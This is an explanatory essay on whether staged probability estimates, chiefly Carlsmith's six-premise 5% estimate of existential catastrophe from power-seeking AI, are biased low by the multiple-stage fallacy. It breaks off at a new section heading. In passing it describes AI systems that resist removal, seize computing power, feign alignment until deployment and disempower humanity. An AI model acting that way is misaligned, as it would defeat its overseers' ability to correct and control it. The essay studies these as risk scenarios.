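# The multiple-stage fallacy charge against moderate estimates of AI risk

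## What the charge says

A forecaster makes a staged estimate by splitting an outcome into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. People who study the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence have used this method several times and have tended to get moderate or low numbers. Critics who think catastrophe is likely object that the method itself lowers the estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

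In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems seeking power their makers never meant them to have would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or permanent loss of control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

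The other number, 77%, comes from Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, who went through a shorter, three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. Carlsmith's own numbers for that version also give about 5%, so the two men were answering the same question. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) suspected that even 77% was a little low. He thought a gap that wide had to reflect real disagreement about AI, which took up most of his comments. But he also objected to Carlsmith's method, worrying that the probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

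### The rule behind a staged estimate

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. To find the chance that three things all happen, one multiplies like this:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. It holds for any events, related or unrelated, and in whatever order one takes them.

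Suppose someone invites Ann, Ben and Cal to the park for a card game that needs all three. The chance of sun is 50%. Each friend has a 90% chance of coming if it's sunny and a 10% chance if it rains. Nothing else links their decisions. Each friend's overall chance of coming is therefore 50%, and someone who multiplies the three 50% chances together gets a 12.5% chance that the game happens.

That answer is much too low. If Ann has turned up, the day is probably sunny, and Ben's chance rises to 82%. If both have turned up, it is almost certainly sunny, and Cal's chance is 89%. The chain rule gives 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%, nearly three times the first answer. The weather is a common cause, meaning an underlying fact that makes several steps true together, so learning that one is true raises the probability of the others. The later numbers, such as Cal's 89%, would look reckless to anyone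 considering each person in isolation.

Multiplying separate probabilities can also give an answer that is too high. If Ann and Ben had quarrelled, and each tended to stay away when the other came, multiplying their separate chances of coming would overstate the odds of a game. The answer is too low only when the steps tend to happen or fail together. Critics of staged estimates of AI risk think the steps in those estimates are related in this way.

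### Yudkowsky's three parts

Yudkowsky set out the fallacy in a March 2016 Facebook post prompted by a forecast from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump must pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and given him about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a version of the argument on a reference site, grants that a low figure in advance may have been reasonable, but says Silver's mistake was in what his numbers implied about Trump's chances once he had come that far.

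Yudkowsky blamed three problems for estimates of this kind.

The problem he put "first and foremost" concerns conditioning. A forecaster may multiply stand-alone probabilities, as in the 12.5% above, or may try to assume that the earlier steps came true but still not adjust the later probabilities enough. Yudkowsky suggested that imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than living through one does, but he was tentative ("Some sort of reverse hindsight bias or something?") and cited no experiment. The conjecture is still plausible, and the second mistake matters more than the first because an author can't rule it out by declaring that the numbers are conditional.

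Then there are the routes that a list of steps leaves out. The chain rule yields the chance that every listed step happens, which is the chance of the outcome only if the outcome needs all of them. An outcome that does is conjunctive; one that any of several things is enough to bring about is disjunctive. Most real outcomes are some mixture, and the full sum has two terms:

P(outcome) = P(all steps) × P(outcome | all steps) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome | some step fails)

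A staged estimate includes the first term and leaves out the second. If a neighbour might stand in for Cal, the card game is more likely than 36.5%, however carefully someone worked out the chances for the three friends. The product is therefore a lower bound. How far the true probability lies above it depends on how likely the outcome is when a step fails, which varies from case to case.

The remaining problem is a habit of giving middling probabilities, well away from 0 and 1. If a step really has an 80% chance and someone splits it into two equally likely halves, each half should get about 89%. Someone who feels that 80% is as confident as one ought to be will give each half 80%, which lowers the step's probability to 64% without any new evidence. If they keep splitting steps this way, the product approaches zero. Yudkowsky thought people who had read about overconfidence were especially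 prone to this error, since they have learned that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time. Yet the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages required roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Soares later made this point about the number of steps against Carlsmith's six premises.

These problems can occur separately, and they need different fixes. If ten independent steps each have a true probability of 99%, their product is about 90%. A forecaster who avoids extreme numbers and gives each step 90% ends up at about 35%, even though the steps are independent and so the error can't come from faulty conditioning. A forecaster could also get every probability on the list right and still give far too low an estimate, because the outcome could happen in a way the list left out.

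Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised readers not to use it either. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The label has stuck among the pessimists, meaning those who put the chance of AI catastrophe well above half, chiefly Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to another low estimate, describes the reasoning as "infamous in MIRI circles".

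### Three claims under one name

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post complained that the name invites equivocation. It could mean that breaking an event into stages is always a fallacy, or only that making the mistakes Yudkowsky lists is one. The label can cover at least three different claims, and they need different evidence.

Nobody claims that the chain rule is wrong. Yudkowsky's first instruction is to multiply conditional probabilities, as the rule requires.

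The charge can also be a claim about human forecasters, that they apply the rule badly and in a consistent direction. The evidence in the 2016 exchange is thin on both sides. Yudkowsky cited Silver's early Trump forecasts and the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of success for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Silver later conceded that his forecasts were overconfident, but according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought the lack of a statistical model might be most of the problem, and he pointed out that one event is little evidence of a probabilistic forecast's accuracy. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that businesses routinely use the method to predict what share of people will get through every step of a sales process, and that it works much better there than guessing the total. Another commenter under the Forum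 copy quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that this kind of breakdown was something the top forecasters "would use all the time".

Those are anecdotes too, and the sales case is an easy one because a company can check its estimate for each step against thousands of customers. No one can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

Some people who use the method acknowledge that it can push estimates down. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast about when highly capable AI will arrive, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied probabilities to reach their estimate, then asked whether their own framework was a trick. They wrote that small probabilities are "nearly guaranteed" once one accepts a product of many uncertain factors, and they warned against using unconditional probabilities in place of conditional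 ones. Carlsmith cited Yudkowsky's post and listed three possible biases that closely match its parts. He added, as the post does not, that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. A forecaster who skips the steps and guesses the total directly may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Two or three striking cases can't show whether staged estimates of AI risk run too low compared with the alternatives.

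The last claim, that a given author applied the rule badly, is the only charge against a particular estimate. To support it, a critic has to either identify a step whose probability should be higher given the earlier steps and explain why, or name a route the author left out and argue that it adds substantially to the total probability. A general human tendency is a reason to check an estimate more closely, and perhaps to raise it slightly. But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares measured how large the tendency is, so we can't use it to determine whether 5% should be 7% or 70%.

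Kaufman's case shows how easily a critic can make the general charge without showing that a particular estimate is wrong. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's cryonics estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". He said it made the errors of conditioning and of missing routes "at great length", but he cited no faulty number. Kaufman denied both errors. In a footnote to *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he had stated that each of his roughly thirty probabilities of failure was conditional on none of the earlier failures having happened, and he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance the odds at which he would sign up.

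Kaufman agreed that the harder half of the conditioning problem, reasoning as though one had watched several unlikely things come true, is really difficult, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. One commenter on the Forum copy illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's own numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the long storage would both go well. If both did go well, there would probably be an explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and in that world somebody would be much more likely to develop the technology for revival. It is unclear from the footnote whether Kaufman's later numbers allowed for this, because it records what he meant to assume and not how far his estimates moved.

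Carlsmith also avoids the crude version of the error, multiplying stand-alone probabilities, because he wrote every premise after the first as conditional on the ones before it. When Soares called those premises "(allegedly conditional)", he was doubting that Carlsmith had raised his probabilities as far as the assumptions required. That doubt needs support from facts about AI, specifically what would have to be true of the world for the early premises to hold and how much more likely that would make the later ones.

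## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers only catastrophes that AI systems cause by seeking power themselves, and only up to 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome. The estimate excludes people using AI to take power and AI disasters that don't involve power-seeking. Someone who thinks those dangers are large could accept the 5% and still put the total risk from AI much higher.

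### The systems he had in mind

By misaligned behaviour, Carlsmith means behaviour that the designers didn't intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that loses money because it misjudged a stock isn't misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. An AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of flawed objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms is misaligned. It could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's whole future. Carlsmith's worry begins when such a system also hacks into other computers to get more processing power, or resists people who try to remove it from control of the grid. People can usually find and repair the damage a system does with the power it already has, but a system that is gaining power works against their efforts to do so.

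He expects the two problems to occur together in capable planners, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective. He finds this hypothesis, called instrumental convergence, plausible, but he also lists it among the points where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties, which he calls APS systems after the initials. They have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They do agentic *planning*, which means they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have *strategic* awareness, meaning that their model can represent what they would gain from having more power over people and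 their surroundings. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability, so some APS systems might not be very threatening, even collectively. This makes the opening premise, that such systems become feasible, more likely to be true, and the later premises about what they go on to do less likely. Someone who is imagining much more powerful systems should therefore expect to give the opening premise a lower probability than he does and the later ones higher probabilities.

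He also distinguishes two standards of safety. A system is fully PS-aligned ("PS" stands for power-seeking) if it wouldn't seek power in misaligned ways on any input that the laws and basic conditions of our universe allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on the inputs it actually receives, so a system that would turn on its owners if it got the chance still meets this standard if the chance never comes. The estimate uses the practical standard. Developers can meet it partly by limiting what a system can do or which situations it encounters, even if they never get its objectives quite right.

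### The premises and their probabilities

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column shows the product so far.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to make practically PS-aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
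| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the reduction comes from the two premises at 40%, which together divide the total by 6.25. The other four together divide it by about 3.1.

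**Feasibility, 65%.** Of his six estimates, Carlsmith argues least for this one. It is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He cites a few reference points from the time. Ajeya Cotra's model, which is anchored to the human brain and extrapolates from machine learning trends, gave more than a 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts' median estimates for 2066 ranged from 3% to over 50%, depending on how the question was worded. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident".

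**Incentives, 80%.** He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only wood available is flammable, he would say there are incentives to build flammable tables. His main reason for 80% is that planning and strategic awareness look very useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their results in complicated, unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error, and a system that can't do that will be of limited use. He also gives some weight to the possibilities that training planners is the cheapest way to get useful systems, and that planning emerges in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it.

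Carlsmith assigns most of the remaining 20% to a world in which collections of specialised systems do the work and don't form an APS system even in combination. He is wary of assuming that a task requires the abilities humans use for it, because he thinks such claims have a poor record. For example, one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars didn't have much of one.

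Carlsmith gave the alignment premise 40%. It compares two difficulties, and he found it much harder to think about than whether full alignment is hard. He expected full alignment to be very hard because developers using something like current machine learning search for systems that behave well by some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind the behaviour. He thought practical alignment might be much easier, since training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe may help a lot, as long as they keep a realistic degree of control over what the system can do and where they use it.

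The premise also requires the misaligned alternative to look worth deploying. A system could achieve this by pretending to be aligned until its makers release it. Carlsmith thought this possible, and in some cases predictable, but he also called it "a fairly specific behavior". The system has to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment to make the pretence worthwhile, and fool people who are probably watching for such deception. Without successful deception, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems, and the prospect of regulation, lawsuits and public anger to discourage developers from releasing doubtful systems.

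Carlsmith also considered, on the other side, that developers might overrate their ability to control a system that is making them a lot of money, and that competition might push some of them to deploy one they know to be dangerous. These considerations make a middling number understandable, but they give little reason to choose 40% over 30% or 60%.

**High-impact failures, 65%.** The threshold is a trillion 2021 dollars summed over all incidents, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith writes that the probability of such failures "goes up a lot" once he conditions on strong incentives and a hard alignment problem, because people are then likely to be building systems that would seek power and that at least some of them are tempted to deploy.

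Carlsmith kept this probability down partly because he expected a good number of warning shots, serious failures short of catastrophe that could prompt a response. The premise can come true only if that response is inadequate. The misaligned systems might also have limited abilities or short time horizons, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid failures on this scale. But he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and he expected the less responsible developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest to follow.

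**Disempowerment, 40%.** A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. Carlsmith could imagine people containing a series of worsening incidents in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure. Each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening enough one might lead to bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He points out that nuclear accidents helped to significantly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

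These corrections could fail for several reasons. AI capabilities might improve so quickly that nobody has time to learn from the failures. Safe methods might be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that careful developers fall behind careless ones. Some misaligned systems might behave well for a long time after deployment and seek power only when the risk of getting caught no longer deterred them. Carlsmith wrote that a world that had reached this point would be "looking dire", but he gave it a 60% chance of avoiding complete disempowerment.

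Carlsmith puts the probability of catastrophe, given a takeover, at 95%, though he admits that he hadn't thought about this premise very much. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the systems that took over would create a good future anyway, perhaps because they were conscious and flourishing, or because intelligent agents tend to converge on cooperative behaviour. He rejects a popular version of this idea, that sufficiently intelligent machines will see what is morally right and want to do it.

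Someone who is already sure of the first two premises can multiply only the other four numbers, which gives 9.9%. Carlsmith noted that the risk would be higher assuming sufficiently advanced systems are developed, or with a deadline later than 2070.

### His caveats

Carlsmith didn't think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave them anyway because he preferred numbers to phrases like "significant risk", and because numbers make it easier for people to see where they disagree.

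Carlsmith knew of the charge before he published. Just before giving his probabilities, he lists the same biases Yudkowsky described: updating too little on the earlier premises, being reluctant to give very high probabilities, and overlooking routes to the outcome that the premises leave out.

He agreed with the last of these. He called the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and gave examples of what it leaves out. Developers might accidentally deploy a misaligned system even though it wasn't attractive to deploy. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that doesn't quite meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "maybe a percentage point or two" for cases like these, which brings his total to 6% or 7%, and he described this adjustment as especially unprincipled.

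By Carlsmith's numbers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one premise fails, so the one or two percentage points he adds imply roughly a 1% to 2% chance of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 if one does. He doesn't state this probability, but it fits his remark that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

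Carlsmith's warning about estimating the total probability directly also applies to arguments with very few premises. Anyone who believes the single claim "AI takes over by 2070" is also committed to views about feasibility, deployment and the failure of every attempt at correction. He suggested that splitting his own argument into many more premises might usefully expose hidden requirements, but he didn't attempt it.

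Carlsmith had two more doubts about the argument as a whole. It struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he had a background sense that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it. Both doubts seem to favor a lower estimate, and he says he tried "hazily" to incorporate them into the probabilities.

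So the six figures probably reflect both his reading of each premise and a discount for distrust of the overall story. He doesn't state the discount's size or which premises it affected. If he took even a twentieth off each of the six numbers, their product would fall by about a quarter. A critic who finds one of his probabilities oddly low may be seeing part of this discount, and can't tell from the reasons he gives for that premise alone.

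### The versions in the appendix

Carlsmith added an appendix that restates the argument in three ways, without commentary. He described it as "an initial step" toward counteracting reluctance to give high probabilities, and possibly also failure to condition fully on earlier premises.

The version that Soares answered with an estimate of 77% has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%); aligning them is much harder than making misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%); and deployed misaligned systems then disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.55%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

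He lowered the alignment figure from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Without those incentives, he reasoned, a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. The two figures are consistent if he would have given the alignment premise about 15% in a world where the incentives were weak:

80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%

The 20% fits less well. If all six of the original premises are true, all three of the shorter version's premises are true, and the shorter version also allows for catastrophes in a world without strong incentives. The shorter version therefore can't be less probable than the longer one, yet its probability comes out at 4.55%, against 5.14% for the longer one. The 20% would have to be at least 23% to remove this inconsistency. The discrepancy is small, and Carlsmith had warned that small differences were just noise.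 Still, he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the discrepancy gives some idea of how rough they are.

The other two versions ask how humanity might avoid the catastrophe. In the shorter of these, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that alignment won't be much harder than the alternative. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the deployed systems won't cause an existential catastrophe. Any one of these is enough, so the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is a sum:

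35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80% = 95.45%

Carlsmith's estimates give the six premises a 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% chance of being false, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. Together, these imply about a 94.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Every number in these two versions is 100% minus the matching number in the original, so both versions had to give the same answers as the original. Rewording could have helped only by making one of the numbers look wrong. Someone comfortable with a 40% chance that power-seeking will scale up to total disempowerment might hesitate over a 60% chance that it won't, and revise both. Carlsmith found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", but he doubted that the appendix did much to remove bias, especially since he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

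### How far the estimate moves

Carlsmith also varied his estimates for the premises. The low-end estimates gave a product of about 0.1%, and the high-end estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Multiplying six uncertain numbers easily produces a 400-fold range, so the width of Carlsmith's range doesn't by itself make his estimate meaningless. His central figures give the same total as assigning 61% to every premise. Assigning 32% to each instead yields 0.1%, and assigning 86% yields 40%. Someone moderately more worried than Carlsmith at every step will therefore get a total about eight times his. Soares's 77% is well above the high end of the range.

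Carlsmith also drew the probability for each premise at random from a range. This narrowed the spread of results, but he pointed out that it misses some correlations. If alignment is harder than he believed, for instance, several of his probabilities may be too low at once, which separate random draws will seldom reproduce. High overall estimates are therefore more plausible than the sampling suggests. He thought variation toward higher risk might be especially worrying.

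In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. The new figure lies above the range in which his estimate had varied with his mood, so the rise was a real change of mind.

Carlsmith's increase can't be explained only by his expecting APS systems sooner. With his other original numbers unchanged, certainty that they would be feasible by 2070 would have raised the product only to 7.9%, or 9.9% with the full two points for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. If he was still multiplying, he must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise or made a larger allowance for what the premises leave out. Faster progress could still have been the underlying cause if he thought it left less time to solve alignment or respond to failures. Raising both 40% premises to 60% would have been enough on its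 own, giving 11.6%.

The following year he cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection. Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes from its conclusion, where he still puts the risk at "greater than 10%" and describes the steps in words. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime, and he expects strong incentives to build them. He finds it "quite plausible" that preventing them from seeking power will be difficult, and plausible that people will deploy them anyway and then fail to contain the results.

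## Whether the number of steps drives the answer

In his 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned that a forecaster can lower a probability just by listing more stages, but he didn't say by how much. Soares offered a rough formula in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If someone splits an argument into n steps that must all come true and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each, they will tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so the product will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, with six steps and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, with three.

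Silver's forecast for Trump fits the formula exactly, with six stages at about 50% each. Carlsmith got about 5% from both a six-premise argument and a three-premise version of it. At 50% per premise, six premises would give 1.6% and three would give 12.5%. Soares pointed out that 5% lies between these numbers and is very close to their geometric mean of 4.4% (the midpoint in terms of ratios). He suspected that the format had produced most of the result.

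| | 50% at every step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three premises | 12.5% | 4.6% | 77% |
| Six premises | 1.6% | 5.1% | 69% |

### How well the formula fits Carlsmith

Two of Carlsmith's six probabilities, 80% and 95%, are too high to count as the hedging Soares had in mind. The other four, two at 65% and two at 40%, are better candidates. They multiply to 6.8%, close to the 6.25% that four steps at 50% would give, so the formula describes most of his argument rather well. Carlsmith gave reasons for every number, but some of those reasons would support a nearby number just as well.

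A middling probability isn't a mistake in itself, though, and the fit counts against Carlsmith only if someone without the habit would probably have given an estimate outside the range from 1.6% to 12.5%. That range is wide, and people have given estimates within it without listing any steps. When Carlsmith defended his estimate in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he cited two surveys that had asked about the outcome directly. Respondents to a 2008 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 at 5%. The AI experts in a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017 also gave a median of 5%, with no target date. Neither survey asked quite his question, and he may have had such figures in mind when he chose his own. AI safety researchers gave higher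 answers, around 30% by one commenter's summary.

The match with the geometric mean is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula predicts a different total for each version, and Carlsmith's six-premise total is about three times its prediction, while his three-premise total is a little over a third of its prediction. The geometric mean would matter only if the two formats had pushed his estimate in opposite directions and he had settled in the middle. Someone trying to keep two versions consistent might do that, but Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises, so he probably took his target total from the longer version, in which case the match is a coincidence.

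If the number of steps decided the answer, Carlsmith's total should have risen eightfold when he went from six premises to three, but it fell slightly. This doesn't refute the charge, because he deliberately made the two versions agree. The last premise of the short version covers the damage, the disempowerment and the catastrophe. His six-premise numbers imply about 25% for those three together, and he wrote 20%. Someone with the same habit of hedging but no total to match might have written 50%, which would have made the answer 11%. The appendix doesn't show what Carlsmith would have written if he had started with the short version.

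### The same six steps in other hands

Other people have assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, and their results are a better check on the formula than his own. Among the reviewers of his report, the philosopher David Thorstad gave numbers that multiply to 0.00002%, while those of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo multiply to 44%. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, complained in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's breakdown of the risk might bias everyone toward low estimates, but Lifland's own six numbers multiply to 30%. Evidently six steps don't force a particular answer. However, the median product for the nine reviewers who put a number on every premise was 3.5%, which is close enough to 1.6% that the format might still pull the typical answer down.

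A larger group gives less support to the idea. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). In the first round, 21 of them worked alone, and their median total was 0.3%, even lower than the formula predicts. But only about a third of their 125 answers were between 30% and 70%, and 28 were 90% or higher, so they didn't reach that total by hedging.

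The superforecasters' totals were low because some of their individual answers were very low. After discussion, during which more superforecasters joined, the group's median for the disempowerment premise was 5%. That number alone divides the total by 20, and the medians for the other five premises multiply to 4.2%. A critic who thinks the superforecasters were badly wrong has to dispute their view of whether people could stop a takeover that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, because merging a few of the other steps would barely help.

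### Soares's two totals

Soares also tried the experiment on himself. He had reached 77% with the three-premise version and guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower figure. He then chose six numbers off the cuff, each rounded to the nearest 5%, and got 69%.

The two totals should have been nearly equal. The short version mainly drops the premise about incentives, which Soares put at 100%, and the longer version otherwise mostly divides the same events more finely. So the gap of about eight points looks like an inconsistency, and Soares took it as a sign that he, too, hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

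This is still only a small piece of evidence, because one man produced both totals in a single set of comments and already expected the second to move in a particular direction. Rounding also matters, since raising one of his six numbers by 5 points would close about half the gap.

The gap also doesn't show which total was wrong. Soares assumed that the longer version had pushed his answer too low, but the shorter one may have let him overlook something that had to go wrong. Kaufman, defending staged estimates in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, thought that working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. Similarly, a forecaster in the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* discussion said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic geopolitical events, such as a skirmish turning into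 a war, and that asking what each further step would require usually lowers the estimate. On that view, a total that falls as steps are added may be getting more accurate. But the forecaster couldn't recall using more than four steps, so this experience doesn't establish that six are safe.

Soares's eight-point loss is also a poor guide to the size of the effect on Carlsmith, because Soares was so confident at every step that his own numbers couldn't have shown a large effect. If Carlsmith's six-premise figure had suffered the same proportional loss as Soares's total, about a tenth, correcting it would raise 5.1% only to 5.7%. But the loss from an extra step depends on the probability a person tends to give it. Each extra step at 95% cuts the total by a twentieth, while each one at 61%, the typical size of Carlsmith's numbers, cuts it by almost two-fifths, and three such steps would cut it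 by more than a factor of four.

### Whether three premises is already the minimum

Carlsmith replied to Soares that even the intuitive argument has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He also thought a version with three premises was "pretty minimal", namely that AI will happen by 2070, that alignment is a real problem that takes work to solve, and that people will fail to solve it and die. He considered these separate claims, all necessary to the argument, and thought a reasonable person could be uncertain about them for largely unrelated reasons. He felt the same way about the six premises in his own argument. He wrote that the charge of "artificially" extending an argument to lower the probability "rings false, at least to my ear" when the argument has only three premises.

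Carlsmith thinks every argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that the steps should reflect that much and no more. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging that prediction should split it up and multiply, and would go badly wrong by treating it as a single claim that deserves a respectable amount of uncertainty. On his view, a general rule in favour of fewer steps doesn't help, because the right breakdown depends on the particular argument.

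Generally favoring alternative routes over required steps wouldn't help either. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of routes, each given a moderate probability, makes an event seem almost certain. If six independent routes each have a 50% chance of leading to a disaster, there is a 98% chance that at least one does.

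Carlsmith's reply rebuts the accusation of padding, since anyone who merged AI's arrival with humanity's failure to control it would probably lose track of what they were estimating. But Soares's formula doesn't require padding. A person who hedges on each step will get a low product from three genuine steps too, so showing that the steps are genuine doesn't show that their probabilities are right.

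The reply does limit how much the number of steps could explain. Suppose Carlsmith had no real information about AI and assigned 50% to every premise. Three premises would give him 12.5%, and the two-stage argument would give him 25%. To reach Soares's 77%, he would need about 92% at each of three steps, or 88% at each of two. He would have to get that confidence from his beliefs about AI, not from shortening the argument.

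### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give each version to different people, so that nobody could adjust their answers to make the totals agree. Researchers would give forecasters with similar backgrounds the same reading, then randomly assign them to estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same date, either directly, through three premises or through six. Comparing the groups' totals would show how much the number of steps matters. If the researchers also split one premise into two parts that nearly imply each other, they could see whether people give the second part a probability of 98% or 99%, as they should. To find out which format is most accurate, they would have to repeat the exercise on questions whose answers later become known.

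Nobody seems to have published a test like this on AI risk. The closest is the superforecasters' survey, in which each forecaster was asked whether the product of their six numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly. Most entered an overall figure that matches the product, apart from rounding, so we can't tell what they would have said without the steps. Where the two clearly differ, the overall figure is usually higher, as Soares would expect. One forecaster's numbers multiply to 0.4%, but the overall figure was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but the overall figure was 5%. That second forecaster's last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, which look like the chances of three separate events, estimated without assuming that the earlier steps had come true. If so, the mistake was in the conditioning, and a shorter list would have helped only by giving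 the forecaster fewer chances to make it.

The superforecasters in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also answered two questions that amount to a two-step version. They gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by 2200. That comes to 2.4%, compared with their overall 1% for the six premises. The formula would have predicted 25% for two steps and 1.6% for six. The two-step version allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe, which should raise its total. But it also started from a milestone they thought less likely than Carlsmith's (40% versus 80%), which should lower it. These differences are large enough to hide a modest effect of the format in either direction.

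A different group of superforecasters estimated AI risk without a list of premises in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate from 88 of them was a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, about the same as the 0.3% from the 21 superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises alone. Near-extinction is a narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment, and the tournament's deadline was 30 years later, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the steps. But under the formula, going from one step to six should cut an estimate by a factor of 32, and there is no sign of a drop that large.

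## Whether the later premises were conditioned on the earlier ones

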